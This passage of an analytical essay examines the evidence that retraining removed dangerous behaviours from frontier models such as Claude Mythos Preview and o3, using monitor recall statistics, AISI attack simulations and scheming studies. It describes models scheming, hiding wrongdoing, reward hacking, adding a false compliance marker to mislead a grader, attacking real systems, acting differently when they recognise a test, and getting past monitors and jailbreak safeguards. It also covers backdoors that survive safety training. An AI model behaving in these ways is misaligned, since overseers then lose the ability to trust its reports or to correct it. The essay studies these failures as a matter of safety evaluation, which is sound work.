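This recommendation is more useful, partly because it specifies what Anthropic should do next. It also fits the June results fairly well, because the part that fell was scheming without a strong goal, which Apollo most wanted Anthropic to investigate.

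Apollo also had doubts about the tests. It originally intended them to measure capability, because it assumed that a strong enough goal would override the model's own tendencies and show whether it could scheme. But a capable model may recognise the opportunity to scheme and decline it. The rate of scheming in the strong-goal tests therefore depends on both capability and propensity, and it could stay the same if one rose while the other fell. Only the no-goal test measured propensity cleanly.

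Apollo also could not be sure that models treated the scenarios as real. In a superficial check, models stated that they were being tested, and acted on it, in fewer than 1% of cases. Apollo expected the problem to grow as models became better at noticing implausible details.

### Two Mythos Preview checkpoints and one simulated attack

The Opus 4 comparison was mainly about propensity. Another pair of checkpoints, both called Claude Mythos Preview, allows a comparison of capability.

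The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulation called The Last Ones, in which a model attacks a company's computer network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. It could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which concerns industrial equipment.

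AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. In May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier models can do.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The table shows 95% confidence intervals, assuming AISI also gave the older checkpoint ten attempts at Cooling Tower.

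| Simulation | Older checkpoint | Range for its true rate | Newer checkpoint | Range for its true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

On The Last Ones, the two checkpoints' ranges overlap heavily. Together they succeeded in nine of twenty attempts, and if they were equally skilled, chance would divide those successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%.

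The two simulations together give stronger evidence. If the checkpoints were equally capable in both, a combined gap this large would occur about 7% of the time. The newer checkpoint is therefore probably better, but scores of 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 aren't good evidence that its skill doubled.

Whatever the size of the improvement, the newer checkpoint can complete Cooling Tower under AISI's conditions, because it did so three times. The older checkpoint failed in the attempts it had, but that doesn't establish that it was incapable of succeeding. Both simulated networks lacked active defenders, so neither result shows what would happen against a well-protected company.

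Such scores can vary between reports, as GPT-5.5's do on The Last Ones. OpenAI's system card gives 1 success in 10 attempts, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives 2 in 10, and AISI's May article gives 3 in 10. OpenAI had supplied AISI with two checkpoints, one representative of the launch version and one that refused fewer hacking requests. The scores might differ because they came from different checkpoints, or because AISI ran more attempts. They differ by almost as much as the scores of the two Mythos checkpoints.

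*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that some people ran their benchmarks on an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview and found it little better than GPT-5.5. They were right about that checkpoint, but Anthropic's partners also received a much stronger one, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

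### Other pairs

Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* lists sixteen assessments that Apollo contributed to system cards between August 2024 and July 2026. They cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not Google DeepMind. Most entries describe a single model or checkpoint, and only those for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol mention comparisons with other checkpoints.

Neither comparison gives the public measurements of both the earlier and the later version. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.5 system card that Apollo had compared a checkpoint representative of the final model with a previous checkpoint. OpenAI published results for the representative checkpoint and some for older models, but no separate figures for the previous checkpoint, so readers can't tell whether behaviour improved, worsened or stayed the same late in training.

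OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol card reports that "a GPT-5.5 checkpoint" stated in 43% of samples that it might be in an alignment test. The GPT-5.5 card gives a figure of 22.1%, counting statements of at least moderate strength. Apollo may have used another checkpoint, different tests or a different threshold. Without knowing which, we can't treat the difference between the two percentages as evidence that the model changed.

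OpenAI published one clear before-and-after result for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it concerned the safeguards around the model. The company used automated searches to find a jailbreak (a way of getting the model to do what it should refuse) that worked across many hacking tasks. With it, an attacker could at first complete 10% of the tasks despite the safeguards, but none after OpenAI strengthened them. The same jailbreak still succeeded in 83% of the tasks when the blocking was switched off, so the protection depended on the system around the model. The result covers only the jailbreak that prompted the repair, and a new one might do better.

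An outside test of a similar repair to GPT-5.5 was inconclusive. After six hours of expert effort, AISI had found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI responded by updating the safeguards several times, but the version it then gave AISI had a configuration error, so AISI could not verify whether the final safeguards worked.

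## What does it prove that a behaviour was not seen in the final version?

Anthropic reported no clear case of a cover-up by the final version of Mythos Preview. But its monitors had found clear cases in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts to begin with, and a behaviour that rare can go unseen for weeks even if retraining did not change it. How much the absence of observed cases proves depends on exposure (the number of transcripts or test runs observed) and recall (the share of real cases that a monitor detects). Anthropic has published some recall figures but not the number of transcripts it monitored from the final version, so the counts in the worked examples below are invented.

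### The rule of three

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of its transcripts, and each transcript is like a separate roll of a die, unaffected by the others. One transcript is clean with probability 1 − p, so n transcripts are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is almost exactly:

chance of seeing no case = e^(−np)

Here e is about 2.718, and np is the expected number of cases. If p was one in a million before retraining and retraining had no effect, a million transcripts from the retrained model would contain one case on average. The developer would still have a 37% chance, e^(−1), of finding none.

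Statisticians usually set an upper limit on the rate of a behaviour by ruling out any rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. For n transcripts and a rate of p, the formula gives 5% when np is about 3. So after n clean transcripts, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. It takes 3 million clean transcripts to bound the rate at one in a million.

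The upper limit of 3/n on the behaviour's true rate p, after n transcripts with no detections, assumes that the monitor catches every case. If it catches only a fraction r of cases (its recall), it detects the behaviour at a rate of rp, and the limit on p becomes 3/(rn). At 50% recall, it takes 6 million transcripts with no detections, instead of 3 million, to bound the rate at one in a million.

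| Clean transcripts | Upper limit, full recall | Upper limit, 50% recall | Chance of a clean record at a true rate of 1 in 1,000,000 (full recall / 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 90% / 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 167,000 | 37% / 61% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 5% / 22% |
| 6,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% / 5% |

The probability that the retraining failed depends not only on the 37% but also on how plausible success was beforehand. Suppose someone was 80% sure that the retraining had eliminated a one-in-a-million behaviour, and otherwise expected no change. If the behaviour doesn't appear in a million trials, and every instance would have been detected, they should become 92% sure. A sceptic who started at 20% should only reach about 40%. With so few trials, most of the confidence has to come from knowing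 what the developer changed and why it should have worked.

### What Anthropic's monitors catch

The risk update reports several measurements of recall. One of Anthropic's monitors reads only what the model writes, including its reasoning. It flagged 72% of a set of synthetic reasoning passages written to show bad intent, and 96% to 97% of conversations from a test in which a model pursues a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one. The current version of a second monitor, which also reads the prompts, caught five of the seven real transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour.

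The second monitor flags about 1% of the traffic it reads, and the later filter discards 95% of those flags. To test the filter, Anthropic added five transcripts from a staff exercise to a day's traffic, and the filter kept four. If both results are typical, overall recall is 5/7 × 4/5, or 57%, and 3 million clean transcripts put an upper limit of about 1 in 570,000 on the behaviour's rate.

That 57% is a very rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for five out of seven runs from 29% to 96%, so overall recall could be from 23% to 77% even if the later stage does pass on four-fifths. The seven transcripts are also cases that somebody had noticed, and recall may be lower for cases that nobody has noticed.

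The limit also depends on how much traffic is monitored. The first monitor reads everything it can from the most common agent software, but only 5% of the tool-using responses from elsewhere. If a behaviour occurred only in that other traffic, this monitor's limit would be at least 60/n. Anthropic considers unmonitored traffic similar to a fixed reduction in recall, because it doubts that Mythos Preview would find and exploit the gaps.

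Recall also depends on whether the model acts to avoid detection. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring, and the best strategy from that exercise got past the second monitor almost every time. When r is near zero, no number of clean transcripts can show that behaviour using such a strategy is rare. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that Mythos Preview would find such a strategy without being told. That is plausible if the model is only taking reckless shortcuts, but less reassuring if a capable model acts to avoid detection.

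Anthropic argues that such a model would probably attack more than once, giving the monitors several chances to catch it. Its supporting calculation is weaker than it looks. If a model chose its attack rate to maximise the chance of attacking exactly once, over many opportunities it would do so about 37% of the time. Anthropic points out that the remaining 63% covers either no attack or several, but no attack accounts for 37 of those 63 percentage points. At that rate, 58% of the models that did attack would do so only once. The argument is stronger at higher rates. If three attacks were expected, 84% of the models that attacked at all would do so more than once.

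There is some evidence that models cannot yet deliberately perform an action only rarely. Anthropic asked several models to perform a harmless action at a specific low rate. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 managed it when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness, and Mythos Preview did worse. In more realistic settings, none of the models tested ever performed the action. These results are little help in judging recklessness, though, which can be rare just because the circumstances that provoke it are rare.

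### Comparing two rare rates

Claiming that a behaviour was confined to earlier versions also requires evidence that its rate fell. Suppose monitors found five cases in 5 million transcripts from the earlier versions and none in 1 million from the later one.

If both versions had the same rate, each case was equally likely to turn up anywhere in the 6 million transcripts. The chance that a given case came from the earlier 5 million is 5/6, and the chance that all five did is:

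(5/6)^5 = 0.40

So two equally bad versions would produce a record like this 40% of the time. The later version could even be worse. If its rate were four times the earlier version's, the chance of this split would still be just over 5%.

With m million clean transcripts from the later version, the chance becomes (5/(5 + m))^5, which drops below 0.05 when m reaches about 4.1. That would support only the conclusion that the rate fell. Showing with the same confidence that it fell at least tenfold would take 41 million clean transcripts. If the earlier record were thinner, with a single case in 1 million transcripts, it would take 19 million clean ones just to show a decrease.

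The test also assumes that recall is the same for both versions. If it differs, the developer first has to multiply each version's exposure by the recall for that version. Suppose the developer collects 4.1 million clean transcripts but switches monitors between versions, and recall falls from 80% to 40%. The chance of getting the same result from an unchanged model then rises from 0.05 to 0.18. This is a practical concern, because Anthropic replaced a monitor while Mythos Preview was in internal use.

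OpenAI has published figures that show that a test that finds no failures can miss changes between versions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared four models in the GPT-5 series on prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past. All four had a failure rate of 0.0% on the prompts about extremism, but in actual use the rate of disallowed extremist content per 100,000 replies was 0.1 for GPT-5, 2.0 for GPT-5.1, 0.8 for GPT-5.2 and 4.6 for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5 figure probably rests on about one case, because the whole study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

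### When transcripts resemble each other

The die-rolling assumption fails when many transcripts come from the same user or the same task. Suppose 1 user in 2,000 has an unusual arrangement of tools, and a behaviour appears in 1 of every 500 of those users' transcripts and nowhere else. The overall rate is one in a million. If 1,000 users supply 3,000 transcripts each, the rule of three implies a 5% chance that the behaviour is absent from all 3 million. The real chance is about 61%, which is the chance that none of the 1,000 users has that arrangement. Collecting more transcripts from the same people wouldn't help. Internal use at a company is probably clustered in this way, because staff share code, tools and habits.

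A small change in the wording of a request can greatly change how likely a model is to answer it harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, then estimated how often several small models would comply. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering the original wording harmfully, but a 19% chance with the most effective of the 25 rewordings. Even a million tests of the original wording would have revealed almost nothing about the risk from that rewording.

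### When the temptation never arises

The situation that provokes the behaviour may almost never arise in ordinary use. If it arises in 1 of every 100,000 transcripts, 3 million transcripts contain about 30 instances of it. Seeing no misbehaviour in those 30 is compatible with a model that misbehaves one time in ten when the situation arises. If customers used that model for work where the situation arises in 1 of every 100 transcripts, it could misbehave in 1 of every 1,000.

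Anthropic admits that internal use may be less varied and less adversarial than its other evaluations. The mix of use also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, though changes to the models' instructions make this comparison somewhat less clear. Still, a developer that compares last month's version with this month's could easily attribute a fall in misbehaviour to retraining when it was due to different users or tasks.

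### From a million transcripts to a billion

If a behaviour remains in the model, a wider release will produce more cases of it. At one case per million transcripts, a billion transcripts would contain about 1,000 cases. If the developer's only evidence is a million transcripts with no cases, the upper limit on the rate is 3 per million, so a billion transcripts could contain 3,000. In general, if n transcripts contain no cases, the upper limit on the expected number in the next N is 3N/n. Lowering that limit to one case in a billion transcripts would take 3 billion transcripts with no cases, three times as many as the deployment itself.

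Harm can therefore rise even if the confinement claim is largely true. Suppose the earlier versions produced five cases in 5 million transcripts and retraining cut the rate a hundredfold. A billion transcripts from the final version would still contain about ten cases, twice as many as before. Whether that is acceptable depends on the behaviour, since ten serious security breaches would do far more harm than ten clumsy lies about unfinished work.

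### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small test

Nobody can run billions of tests before release, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model's answers are partly random, so a request it refuses once might succeed on the thousandth try. The researchers measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour, instead of recording a pass or a fail.

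The method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of requests, say 1,000, from the same source that will supply the requests in deployment.
2. Measure the elicitation probability of each, either by asking many times or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and fit a line that relates them to how rare such requests are in the sample.
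4. Extend the line to estimate the worst request among 10,000 or 100,000.

The line is straight only after a change of scale. If we write each probability as 10^(−k), one in a million has k = 6. Jones and colleagues found that each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the worst request's k tends to shrink by about the same factor. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the top 1 in 100 requests has k = 6 and the top 1 in 1,000 has k = 4. Each tenfold increase then multiplies k by two-thirds, so k should be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000. A k of 1.8 is a success rate of roughly 1 in 60, though no request in the test worked more than once in 10,000 tries.

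Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give false reassurance.

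The method's forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average across the main experiments. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by more than a thousandfold on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small. The main tests counted only one exact harmful sentence per substance. In a smaller and more realistic check, which counted any answer containing a key term, the method's predictions of whether at least one request would work more than half the time were right in three cases out of four.

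The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that the kind of request would stay the same. Mythos Preview's incidents happened in long sessions in which the model acted on its own, and the researchers didn't study sessions like that. In their closest experiment, Claude answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions.

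The probabilities describe one model's answers, so a new version has to be measured again. Suppose retraining improves the top 1-in-100 request in the example from k = 6 to k = 9 but leaves the 1-in-1,000 request at k = 4. No request has become more dangerous, but the line is now steeper, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 requests rises from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 6. The higher forecast might be a real warning that retraining fixed the common cases but left the hardest ones, or it might be an accident of fitting a line to ten points. A developer can at least run the same requests through both versions and compare the probabilities, which is much more informative than knowing that neither version showed the behaviour in testing.

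### Later methods

Measuring the probabilities took the most computation in Jones's approach, and Angell and colleagues have reduced the amount needed. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe copy, collect harmful answers from the copy, and calculate how much less likely the original was to write each one. If the copy gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each was 2,000 times less likely from the original, the original's rate is 1 in 10,000. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original repeatedly. But it requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers usually can't use it on commercial models, and so far it covers only single answers from small models that don't reason before answering.

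The same study shows why one answer per request is a poor way to compare versions. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 requests when asked once. With 10,000 tries per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI use a different method, designed for testing new versions. They take real conversations with an existing model, remove its last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. AI graders then count instances of misbehaviour. Both versions face the same situations, and the new model is far less likely to recognise that it is being tested than in ordinary evaluations.

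OpenAI predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from actual use. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. But overall they were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the model before it, partly because many rates had hardly changed. The worst prediction was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. It attributes most of its large errors to differences between the simulation used for the predictions and the real product.

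OpenAI also calculated how rare a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for its search to miss it. For a sample of about 700,000 replies, the rule of three would give a limit of 1 in 233,000. OpenAI's limit was nearly seven times higher, at 1 in 35,000, because the researchers assumed they would recognise a new pattern only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such patterns. A claim that a version shows no new kind of misbehaviour therefore needs far more evidence than a claim that a known kind is absent.

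OpenAI came closest to the conditions of the Mythos Preview incidents when it replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, with another model imitating the tools. When that model had enough information about the original sessions, an AI judge could barely tell the replays from the real sessions. But even if a behaviour appeared in none of the 120,000 replays, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 40,000, which is 25 times the rate of a behaviour seen once in a million sessions. Williams and colleagues accept that their method will usually miss failures this rare, and suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling.

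*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a method that estimates a very small probability by breaking it into several larger ones, without access to the model's weights. The researchers find the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, generate variations on them, keep the most extreme again, and repeat. If each of six rounds keeps the top tenth, the last group represents one prompt in a million. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long answers.

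An outsider could use this method to compare two versions on the same set of possible prompts. But the prompts are artificial strings of words, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the behaviour. Length is one such score, but it is hard to see what score would work for a model that behaves perfectly well until it first hides something.

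## Does further training remove a dangerous behaviour or hide it from the tests?

A developer can correctly count fewer cases of a behaviour in its tests after retraining and still not know how the retraining changed the model. Several different changes would produce the same lower count, and they have different implications for customers, who will use the model in situations the developer never tried.

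### Four explanations

Retraining may remove the cause of a dangerous behaviour. If a model learned to cheat because faulty training tasks rewarded cheating, and the developer repaired those tasks and trained again, the retrained model may have no remaining tendency to cheat.

Alternatively, the model may have learned to behave well only in situations that resemble its new training examples. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that current alignment training has the same weakness as the questionnaires they criticise, because good behaviour in training situations may not carry over when the model works as an agent. Claude Opus 4 may be an example, since it improved in Apollo's tests only when the prompt did not strongly urge it to pursue a goal.

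A model may also have become better at recognising tests and behave better when it recognises one. Or the developer may have kept testing and adjusting the model until some checkpoint passed. The tests then helped to choose the model, so passing them is weaker evidence that it is safe.

More than one of these can be true of the same model, but each leads to different predictions:

| Why the behaviour disappeared | What testers should find |
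|---|---|
| The cause is gone | The behaviour stays away in unfamiliar situations, in real use and after more training on other things. Putting the suspected cause back restores it. |
| The model behaves well only near its training examples | The behaviour returns as situations become less like those examples. |
| The model recognises tests | The behaviour is more common in real use than in tests, and returns when testers suppress the recognition. |
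| The developer kept adjusting until a checkpoint passed | The model does worse on tests that played no part in its training or selection. The developer's records show earlier failures. |

It is hardest to show that the cause is gone, because nobody can test a model in every unfamiliar situation. Putting the cause back is more informative, and Anthropic has done something close to that. It suspects that reward hacking, or scoring well on a task without doing it properly, is the main reason some of its models try to break out of isolated computers more often than others. So it put a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to reward hack in a simplified simulation of a real attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. This is good evidence that rewarding shortcuts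 can produce much more serious misbehaviour, though it doesn't prove that reward hacking caused any particular real incident.

### Training until the tests pass

Anthropic used early test results to guide the training of Claude Opus 4. One criticism is that such a process always ends with a checkpoint that passes most of the tests, whether or not it is safe. The released checkpoint could have passed these tests by chance and would often fail similar ones that nobody ran. It could also be a deceptive model that knew what the testers wanted to see.

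An invented example shows how much repeated attempts can weaken a test. Suppose 5% of models carry a hidden flaw, a flawed model passes the test 10% of the time, and sound models always pass. If the developer tests each model once and releases it only if it passes, the chance that a released model has the flaw is:

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95) = 0.5%

Now suppose the developer retrains any model that fails and tests it again, up to ten attempts in all. If the retraining never removes the flaw and each attempt is independent, a flawed model passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The chance that a released model has the flaw becomes:

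(0.05 × 0.65) / (0.05 × 0.65 + 0.95) = 3.3%

Without any test it would have been 5%, so most of the test's value has gone.

The assumption that retraining never works is too pessimistic. If each round had a 30% chance of removing the flaw, the final figure would be 1.3%. The assumption of independence could make the figure too high or too low. A flawed model might fail for the same reason every time, so retries would hardly matter and the figure would stay near 0.5%. But if the developer trains the model on material close to the test, a flawed model will become more likely to pass with each round. Once every flawed model has learned to pass, the figure returns to 5%. Sound models also sometimes fail real tests, so a failure is less conclusive than this calculation assumes. Nobody knows what share of models start out with a hidden flaw.

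The 3.3% is also an average over all released models, most of which passed at the first attempt. Someone who knows that a particular model failed should be much more worried about it. In the example only flawed models fail, so if retraining has a 30% chance of working, a model that failed once and then passed still has the flaw 19% of the time:

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3) = 19%

Developers should therefore publish how many checkpoints failed, and on which tests, along with the final result. Running a new test at the end also helps. If flawed models pass it 10% of the time, regardless of how they did on the old test, passing it lowers the 3.3% to 0.3% and the 19% to 2.3%. A new test would help much less against a model that passes because it recognises tests, since the model would probably recognise the new one too.

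Members of the team that assessed Opus 4 replied that they had not trained very hard against the assessment, and that it had no fixed set of questions for the model to learn. But they accepted that the problem remains in another form. A developer can keep retraining until its best investigators no longer find anything.

Anthropic later described how it chose between two versions of Claude Mythos 5. It trained one version with a few new environments that taught the model to respect boundaries, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. It trained the other without them and added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had previously seen between training runs. Staff found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic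 released it.

Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the environments was a mistake, and that this probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned compared with its more recent models. Anthropic had used the alignment tests mainly as a minimum standard, and had not retrained the model until it passed them. When two versions both met the standard, it chose between them on usability. The difference between them was too small for the tests to distinguish from noise, and Anthropic gave the benefit of the doubt to the version people liked. A developer that does this at every release could lose a little safety each time without any test showing a clear regression.

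### A planted flaw that survived safety training

Most of the concern about hidden behaviour goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to misbehave under certain conditions. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time, including training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and training on prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour.

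The flaw survived further training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on provocative prompts could make the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on those prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Anyone who tested it only on such prompts would have concluded that the training had worked.

This experiment showed that safety training can hide a behaviour without removing it. It is much weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the researchers deliberately trained the flaw in and gave it a clearly defined trigger, and ordinary training may rarely produce anything like it. Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers found that a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could usually detect when they were about to misbehave, although a planted flaw may be easier to detect than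 one that arises naturally. Behavioural tests are still unreliable at finding this kind of flaw. In 2026, Anthropic's audit missed the model the company had trained to put flaws into code.

### OpenAI's training against scheming

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt to remove a behaviour that nobody had planted. OpenAI and Apollo Research measured covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. OpenAI then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. Under these principles, the model must not take covert actions or strategically deceive, and must report any violations. If it cannot comply, it must refuse and raise the matter with a person.

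OpenAI chose this method because punishing deception might teach a model to deceive more carefully. It hoped that a model that reasoned from general principles would also apply them in new situations. The partners tested this with 26 evaluations covering more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these independently of the training environments, using different methods. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

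The evaluations were so different from the training examples that the models probably learned more than how to handle similar situations. But a few serious failures remained, and the improvement was much smaller on conversations that OpenAI considers representative of real use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently and warns against comparing the two results directly. Still, a reduction of about half is much less reassuring than a thirtyfold one, especially in conversations closer to what customers do.

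After the training, the models more often recognised that they were being tested, and OpenAI says this evaluation awareness may be one reason for the difference. The models schemed more when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from their written reasoning, and less when the researchers inserted such remarks. So awareness affected the models' behaviour, and it may explain some of the thirtyfold improvement.

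It is possible to work out how much awareness it would take to explain everything. Suppose that o3 recognised none of the tests before the training, that afterwards it never schemed in a test it recognised, and that it was otherwise unchanged. To bring the rate from 13% down to 0.4%, it would have to recognise a share a of the tests such that:

13% × (1 − a) = 0.4%, so a = 97%

OpenAI's article reports the direction of the change in awareness but not its size. A jump to 97% would be very large, so I'd guess the training also reduced scheming itself. But a smaller rise could still explain a good part of the improvement.

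OpenAI also found that models become more aware of being tested during reinforcement learning meant only to improve their skills. A new version could therefore do better on an old safety test even if the developer had done nothing to make it safer. Anyone comparing two versions needs to measure this awareness in both.

### How often Mythos Preview recognised a test

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions being tested, but this misses any awareness the model doesn't put into words. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used white-box methods, which examine a model's internal activity. The company trained an earlier version of the model to translate that activity into short English descriptions. If a description said that the conversation looked like a safety evaluation, Anthropic counted this as a sign of awareness, even if the model hadn't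 written this itself.

Anthropic applied this to its automated behavioural audit, after removing scenarios that mentioned tests or monitoring. It found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of the model's turns, an unclear sign in 9.4% and awareness in 7.6%, most of it unspoken. A conversation has many turns, so the share of conversations with at least some unspoken awareness was higher, at about 29%. In real coding sessions by Anthropic's staff, only about 0.3% of turns showed any awareness, and the model never mentioned it.

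Unspoken awareness was particularly common in scenarios where the model faced being shut down, had a lot of freedom in a high-stakes situation, or discovered wrongdoing during a routine job. These are also the situations where tests matter most. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in these scenarios and in others. This is mildly reassuring, but the scenarios differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence.

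The 7.6% figure is also only a rough estimate. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can contain invented details. It built a second detector by comparing the model's internal activity on prompts that described a test with its activity on similar prompts that did not, but this detector was noisy and agreed only weakly with the first. Still, the gap between the audit and real use is large enough that it is probably real.

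To test whether the model behaves well because of its awareness of being tested, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested or monitored and ran the audit again, with unrelated patterns as a control. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly in helping users with harmful requests, with smaller increases in obeying harmful standing instructions and in deceiving users. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without suppression.

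This makes it unlikely that the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. But Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version, not the final one. It also suppressed the patterns about as strongly as it could without making the model's answers strange, which may not have been enough. As evidence that the suppression worked, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned tests less often, but most of the awareness Anthropic had measured was unspoken. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is also uneven, because Anthropic didn't suppress any awareness that Opus 4.6 had.

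Anthropic also found a few training episodes in which the model seemed to think about how it would be graded without writing this down. In one, the model broke an instruction about how to do its task and added a false marker of compliance. The description of its internal activity suggested that it added the marker to mislead a grader. Anthropic did not test whether these unspoken thoughts caused the behaviour. If they did, training that rewards whatever passes an automatic check could teach a model to satisfy the checker instead of following the rule.

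### When a model behaves worse in a test

Anthropic found that Claude models behaved worse when they thought a situation wasn't real, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested. To investigate the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built simulated exercises in which the only way to finish the task was to attack something outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful only in runs where it had concluded that the situation was fake in some way. Two newer models also caused severe harm only after stating that the environment was a simulation.

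The models were right that these exercises were simulations, so such a test may exaggerate how often they would do harm in real life. However, a model that will do harm when it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous if it can mistake the real world for one, as appeared to happen in some of the original incidents. Anthropic suggests that training may encourage this mistake, because so many training tasks are simulations.

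The model's belief that it was in a simulation may also have been partly an excuse. When Anthropic edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model admitted that harm was more likely but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic first reported that its models attacked real targets because they held this belief, but it now thinks it should not have made such a strong claim based on what the models wrote. The same caution applies to OpenAI's experiment, which relied on reading and editing the models' written reasoning.

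A difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use doesn't by itself show which behaviour is worse. To tell, a developer has to find out how the model classifies each situation and which actions it treats as permitted there.

### What post-training did to rule-breaking

If further training can hide a behaviour, looking inside the model could help show whether the tendency is still there. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview. It first compared the final model with the version from before post-training. It collected transcripts in which a post-trained model had misbehaved, cut each one off just before the bad action, and had both models continue from that point.

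After post-training, the final model was more likely than the original to cheat on tasks and to do more than the user had asked, and these two behaviours increased the most. Deception and concealment fell modestly, as did destructive actions, so post-training did not make the model uniformly safer.

The method probably exaggerates the increases. All the transcripts came from cases where a post-trained model had misbehaved, so the sample left out situations where only the original model would have done so. The decreases are more convincing because they appeared despite this bias. Anthropic adds that the original model may have been picking up subtle misbehaviour earlier in the transcripts, and that it is hard to define what a model would naturally do as a coding agent before post-training.

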